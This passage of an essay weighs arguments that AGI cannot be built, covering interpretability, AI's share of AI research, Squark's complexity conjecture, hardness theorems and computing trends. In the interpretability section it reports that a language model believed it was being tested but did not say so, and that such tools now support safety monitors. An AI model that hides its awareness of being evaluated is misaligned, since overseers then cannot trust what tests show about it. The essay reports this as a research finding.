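Sutton agrees with Dreyfus, and partly with Landgrebe and Smith, that people cannot write out a mind as a set of rules, but he draws the opposite conclusion about whether they can build one. If he is right, much of the record of failure is evidence against designing intelligence by hand but only weak evidence against training it. But his essay is a summary of history, not a proof. His examples are tasks with clear measures of success, and human insight still mattered in them, as in the design of networks suited to images. People also still need to understand how to set up a successful search. A pessimist can claim that they lack this understanding too, but that returns to the argument that the search is too hard.

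Attempts to understand trained networks show that researchers can build far more than they can explain. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months, and wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

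Our partial understanding of language models is improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to put the model's internal activity into words, and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey reports that such tools now support Anthropic's monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

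Some researchers think that networks are much easier to understand than this suggests. In 2023 Nick Cammarata could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates, as a working hypothesis, that only 2% to 4% of the neurons in a larger and more recent model remain a mystery. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, since they may do something quite different in combination.

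The premise that building requires understanding is false whichever of them is right. If Cammarata is wrong, developers have built capable systems that they still do not understand. If he is right, they understood GPT-2 XL about seven years after OpenAI built it. Either way, a pessimist can still say that AGI is different from every system so far and does require understanding in advance, but this needs an argument of its own. (Whether people can safely control a machine they do not understand is a separate and more worrying question.)

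### AI systems that share the work

If the obstacle is the limits of human minds, it also matters that people no longer do all the research. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI development work the company's own models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

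The estimate uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human involvement. At the second-highest level, "Leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the figures on its internal messages and documents and had its own models rate the work, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

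Even if Claude does a large share of the work, progress may not be much faster. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time and go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because Claude's part takes time and people have to check it, or larger, because Claude also helps with the rest.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more computation and organisational investment. But according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google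 DeepMind in late November called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

The two companies' figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Neither shows that AI systems can supply an insight that people are incapable of having, but they do show that the builders are no longer only human. This weakens any direct argument from the limits of human understanding to the limits of what anyone can build. The figures also affect the argument from past failures. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main research platform at any one time in August. If even a small part of their work is worth as much as human research, effort is growing faster than the number of researchers, and Davidson's method would have to count more trials for each future year.

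## What a sound argument would have to establish

An argument that nobody can build an AGI has to cover every builder, including people who work with AI systems, and every method available to them. None of the arguments so far does this. Their failures suggest what a sound argument would need:

1. a precise target
2. a stated class of methods that includes prior knowledge, human data and the copying of brains
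3. a lower bound on the cost of the actual problem, as opposed to the worst case
4. figures that make this cost prohibitive for a mind of human ability
5. an explanation of how evolution and children succeed
6. no implication that people cannot do things they have already done

### Target and methods

An argument that doesn't define its target precisely can end up being about tasks that people cannot do either. Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, the problem of working out what an action leaves unchanged. Someone who moves a cup knows at once that the walls are still the same colour, but a program that rechecked every fact after every action would soon be overwhelmed. Guerzhoy notes that the problem is intractable in general, but also that the argument includes no claim that people always solve it exactly. An AGI would not have to solve it exactly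 either.

For language, Guerzhoy suggests an expanded Turing test as one possible target. A machine would pass if people could not tell its language from a person's in any setting, even when experts checked its knowledge and reasoning. Some sceptics would reject this definition, and it covers less than AGI does. A proof would also need a mathematical definition, which this test does not provide.

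A sound argument would have to specify which methods it covers, because the difficulty of one method doesn't show that every method is as difficult. AIXI*tl* and a rerun of evolution would both take an infeasible amount of computation, but nobody has to use either. A pessimist may exclude some methods, as long as the conclusion is limited to the rest. For instance, an argument about machines that learn from scratch does not apply to a machine that learns from a library.

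Copying the brain belongs in the class because builders can copy parts of it, even though nobody can yet copy a whole brain. For example, the general layout of the convolutional networks that did so well on photographs is based on what biologists had learned about vision in animals.

### Bounds and constants

Theorems about all possible cases are easy to misapply to a case that somebody gets to choose. A commenter in a LessWrong thread, *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, gives an example. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, but it is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that prints a word and ends. Similarly, even if no fast method could find an intelligent program in every space of designs, builders would only need a method that works in the space they have chosen.

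The thread began with the worry that an AI could not satisfy human values even approximately. This worry started from the unique games conjecture, which concerns networks in which each link restricts the colours of the two points it joins. The conjecture implies that, for some number of colours, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some colouring satisfies at least 99% of the restrictions from networks where no colouring satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture was unproved at the time, but in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse*.

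This result strengthens the pessimists' position in one respect. For some problems, even a good approximation may be hard to guarantee, which weakens the common reply to hardness theorems that builders need only a good solution, not the best one. Suppose that a museum wants a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. A simple method is to pick any unguarded corridor, put a guard at each end, and repeat until every corridor is guarded. Every solution needs at least one of those two guards, so this method never uses more than twice as many as necessary. One commenter explains that, if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better result for every museum.

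But the guarantee has to hold for every museum, including one that an enemy designed to be difficult. Another commenter points out that real problems do not come from an enemy and usually have structure that makes them easier. The first commenter replies that difficult cases do turn up in practice, for example in circuit design, and that average cases of most natural NP-complete problems look about as hard as the worst ones. If so, builders cannot assume that their problem is an easy one. A sound argument that intelligence cannot be built would still have to show that the problem is a hard one, rather than assume it.

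The figures matter too. *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit. That is too dismissive. A commenter in the unique games thread defends the rule of thumb that a problem has a practical method if and only if it has a polynomial-time one, while admitting exceptions.

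A computation that grows exponentially can still be feasible when *n* is large. Both 2ⁿ and 2^(*n*/100) are exponential, but when *n* is 5,000, the first is about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ and the second about 10¹⁵. An ordinary graphics card can do 10¹⁵ operations in a minute or two. A pessimist who has proved that the computation needed for AGI grows exponentially would still have to say how large *n* is for a human mind, and which of these two formulas the growth resembles.

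### Squark's conjecture

Evolution is missing from most arguments for infeasibility or comes up only in passing. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, which Squark posted in February 2015, is the most explicit attempt to explain how evolution could succeed where engineers would fail.

Squark starts with a score for a program's intelligence, building on a measure by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The score is roughly the program's average success over all possible problems, with more weight on simple ones. The ideal way to make predictions for such problems is Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the data so far, with more weight on short programs. No computer can do this exactly. A computer can do it if each program may run for at most *T* steps, but the whole calculation takes about *T* × 2^*T* steps, which is about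 10³² for *T* = 100. Squark adds that the task would become tractable, under certain assumptions, for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

People think, and presumably have no such machine in their heads, so Squark does not conclude that thinking itself is intractable. Squark instead conjectures that an intelligent program can run quickly but is extremely hard to find, because its code has high Levin-Kolmogorov complexity. The Levin-Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the smallest value of *l* + log₂ *t* over all programs of *l* bits that print the string in *t* steps. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a program of perhaps 100 bits can print it in about a million steps, for a total of about 120. A string of a million random coin tosses has a complexity of about a million, because the shortest way to produce that exact string is to list it.

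If intelligent code is so hard to find, natural selection should have failed too. Squark answers that it nearly always does fail, and that people exist because it succeeded somewhere in an infinite universe. (In a later note, Squark called this treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".)

Luck raises a problem of timing. Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history, but the most obvious place for a hard step in intelligence is between chimpanzees and humans, after hundreds of millions of years in which brains had improved gradually. It would be odd if all that ordinary improvement had finished just before the lucky event. Squark therefore divides intelligence into two modules:

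1. An easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, evolves alongside a crude mechanism that handles a narrow range of problems.
2. By an enormous stroke of luck, a hard module appears that does the crude mechanism's job far better.
3. The hard module replaces the crude mechanism, and natural selection quickly adapts the easy module to it. Chimp-like animals become human.

On this account, the easy module did not have to be finished before the lucky event, because much of its improvement came afterwards, as if someone had put a racing engine into a family car and then upgraded the brakes and gearbox to match. Squark admits that the account would be less plausible if some other necessary trait had evolved just before the event. The best candidate Squark can think of is hands, which appeared about 100 million years ago, and Squark considers that early enough to avoid the problem.

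The practical conclusion is that engineers will not find the hard module without reverse engineering the brain. Once they had done that, they could either improve the easy module or write a new one around a copy of the hard one.

### Objections to the conjecture

One commenter tested the two modules against the AI of 2015. If the step from worm to chimpanzee was easy and the step from chimpanzee to human was hard, programs should have matched chimpanzees first. Instead they beat people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which no chimpanzee can play, but could not recognise objects in a jungle or control a body as well as a wolf. Squark replied that such programs were narrow and failed at creative tasks, such as proving theorems or formulating theories of physics.

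That was a reasonable reply in 2015, but it is weaker now. AI systems have since proved many theorems, and nobody had to extract a hard module from a brain first. A defender could correctly say that these systems did not start from scratch, because they learned from text by people who have the hard module. But then a builder with enough text does not need to start from scratch either, so the conjecture does not apply.

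Squark also wrote that the hard step, if there is one, must lie beyond what AI software could do at the time. This was a sensible response to the evidence, but defenders can repeat it after every advance, just as they can keep calling for stricter tests.

The commenter who compared programs with chimpanzees also objected to the measure of intelligence. A good cipher can turn a short key into a long stream of digits. Predicting the stream counts as a fairly simple problem under the measure, because a short program produces the stream, but no efficient program is likely to predict it. Squark compared such problems to impossible exam questions, which don't affect anyone's rank because everyone scores zero on them. This answer works for ranking programs, but it doesn't remove the commenter's suspicion that the theory makes intelligence look intractable because it includes so many intractable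 problems. If people score zero on the impossible questions, the difficulty of those questions is no reason to think that a program with a human score is hard to find.

Levin-Kolmogorov complexity may also be the wrong measure of difficulty because, as another commenter points out, running time barely affects it. A search that takes 2¹⁰⁰ years adds only about 160 bits, whereas a description of the problem may take tens of thousands. A high value could therefore mean that the code takes an astronomically long time to find, or just that the code is long.

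The definition shows what follows for a builder who already has some information. If the complexity of the code is *V*, a method of length *l* needs at least

*t* ≥ 2^(*V* − *l*)

steps. Suppose that *V* is 33,000 bits. A method of 1,000 bits would then need at least 2³²⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is hopeless, but one of 32,950 bits might need only 2⁵⁰. For a method of 33,000 bits or more, including its data, the formula sets no limit at all, and a developer's training text is vastly longer than that. The true *V* could be much larger than 33,000, but Squark gives no estimate.

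A third difficulty, raised by the same commenter, is that random strings are easy to produce even though they have the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only the length of the shortest program. Squark answered that the conjecture uses the Levin version, but the point holds for that version too. Anyone can toss a coin a million times and get a string with a complexity of about a million. It is hard only to produce a particular string chosen in advance. Builders do not need a particular AGI, so even if every AGI had high complexity, Squark would also have to show that AGIs are rare.

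### The arguments compared

The table applies the six requirements to Squark's conjecture and five other arguments:

| Argument | Target | Methods | Actual problem | Cost at human scale | Evolution and children | Existing achievements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-free-lunch theorem | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ingenia Theorem | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Complex systems (Landgrebe and Smith) | Partly | Yes | No | Not needed | Partly | Partly |
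| Squark's conjecture | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Cost of rerunning evolution | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record of failed attempts | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible problem, so it doesn't define a target for the problem that builders face or bound its difficulty. It also covers only methods that learn from scores, which excludes gradient descent. If the theorem did apply, the search would need as much computation as blind search, which is certainly too much. But then natural selection would also do no better than chance, and nobody could learn from experience.

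The Ingenia Theorem formally defines its target as doing slightly better than chance at human-like behaviour, but its proof switches to arbitrary patterns and so gives no bound for human behaviour. It covers all learning from examples, but neither practice on tasks that a computer can mark nor the copying of brains. It gives a rate of growth but no figures. Van Rooij and colleagues do not explain how children learn from examples, and Guerzhoy showed that their proof would also rule out telling bright images from dark ones.

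Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as coping with new situations but do not specify how well a machine must cope. Their argument covers anything a computer can run, but they do not prove that adequate mathematics is impossible. Since they claim that AGI is impossible in principle, they need not estimate the resources it would require. They can say that evolution produced intelligence without a mathematical model, but they cannot explain why engineers could not do the same. Their theory does not cover games and mathematics, but the recent progress on freelance projects is harder for them to explain.

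Squark's score for intelligence is precise, but nobody has calculated where people fall on it. The conjecture explicitly excludes copying the brain but does not account for learning from human data. It is unproved and gives no figures. It explains how evolution produced intelligence, by luck, and how children acquire it, by inheriting the hard module. It was consistent with the AI that existed in 2015, but is harder to reconcile with the theorems that AI has proved since.

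The estimate for rerunning evolution is nearly the reverse. The target is clear and the estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP is prohibitive, but a whole planet could perform that much computation, and children inherit the result. Nothing people have built contradicts the estimate. However, it covers only one method, so it gives an upper bound on the computation needed to produce intelligence, while the argument needs a lower bound.

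An argument from the record of failed attempts also has a clear target, and it is compatible with the fact that evolution produced intelligence and children develop it. But the record covers only the methods people have tried, and it doesn't establish what resources building intelligence would take, or even a minimum. In 2025, the same reasoning would have ruled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

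No argument in the table gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the actual problem, so none can establish that AGI is infeasible, even if it meets the other criteria.

### From cost to delay

A pessimist can still defend the weaker claim that AGI needs far more computation than anyone has today. While computing power keeps growing, this is a claim about time. If AGI needs *F* times as much computation as builders can now afford, and the amount they can afford grows by a factor of *g* each year, the delay in years is

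log *F* / log *g*.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, each further factor of ten in cost adds about two and a half years. The next table also shows the delay if growth slows to 1.5-fold, and if training methods become three times as efficient each year on top of the 2.5-fold growth, which makes 7.5-fold in total:

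| Extra computation needed | Growth of 1.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 17 years | 7.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 million times | 34 years | 15 years | 6.9 years |
| 1 trillion times | 68 years | 30 years | 14 years |

Even a very large shortfall would therefore mean a delay of decades at most, as long as growth continued. The same applies when the computation required grows exponentially. If every extra bit in the size of a problem doubles the computation required, each bit adds about nine months at 2.5-fold annual growth, so a problem 100 bits too large could be solved after 76 years. But computing power cannot grow at this rate for 76 years, which gives pessimists a better argument.

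Growth has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that it was roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip was new. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the supply of chips has grown more slowly. Runs can outgrow the supply only by using a larger share of it. If the supply grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows fivefold, that run's share doubles every year. Starting from 1% of the world's AI chips, the largest run would need all of them in less than seven years.

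Power is another limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. One of the largest, which Anthropic uses in Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. If the record started there and kept doubling at that rate, in a little under ten years a single data centre would draw about 3,500 gigawatts, roughly the world's average electricity use today. At the same price per gigawatt, it would cost about $110 trillion, close to what the world economy produces in a year, so the trend has to slow down well before then.

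More efficient chips would still help. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, faster than the record for power. The difference implies that computation per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. If power stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at that rate, each tenfold increase in computation would take about six and a half years instead of two and a half.

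So a pessimist who could show that AGI needs a trillion times more computation than today's largest runs would have a serious case. Ten more years of the single-site trends would increase computation only about 100,000-fold, and the rest would have to come from slower improvements in chips and from better methods. But the pessimist would have to show that every method needs that much computation, which again requires a lower bound.

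Training a system can also take a different amount of computation from running it. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If we had enough computing capacity to train an AGI but only a tenth of what we needed to run it, 4.6-fold annual growth would close the gap in about a year and a half.

### Claims that AGI is inevitable

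Optimists who say that AGI is near or inevitable should meet a similar standard. The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but not how soon people could build it or whether they ever will. Nuclear fusion powers the Sun, but more than 70 years of research have not yet produced a commercial fusion power station.

For AGI to be inevitable, people must find a method that works and have enough computation to use it, somebody must be willing to pay, and no disaster or ban may stop them. Someone who gives each of these four conditions a 90% probability and treats them as independent should give AGI a probability of only about 66%. Chalmers's conclusion applies only if nothing prevents AI, but other optimists often drop that condition.

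Some optimists expect self-improving AI systems to overcome the remaining obstacles. A commenter in the unique games thread warns that even a very fast search of haystacks will not find a gold needle if none of the needles are gold. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, so the warning applies mainly to claims about intelligence far above that level. Self-improving systems could still run out of chips or power before they found a way to build AGI.

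High scores on tests do not show that AGI is near, either. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. This is a small test at one organisation, and the models may soon pass it. But anyone who used the index to judge how well the models do ordinary office work would have overestimated them.

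It would be unfair to demand a mathematical proof from optimists. Guerzhoy thinks that if a machine with human-level language ever appears, people will see it working before anyone proves that it is at the human level, and well before anyone could have proved that such a machine was possible. A pessimist also has to rule out every method, whereas an optimist who claims only that AGI is feasible needs just one that works. Until somebody builds such a machine, optimists can use the brain, the record of progress and the trend in costs to argue that AGI is feasible or likely, though none of this evidence makes it certain.
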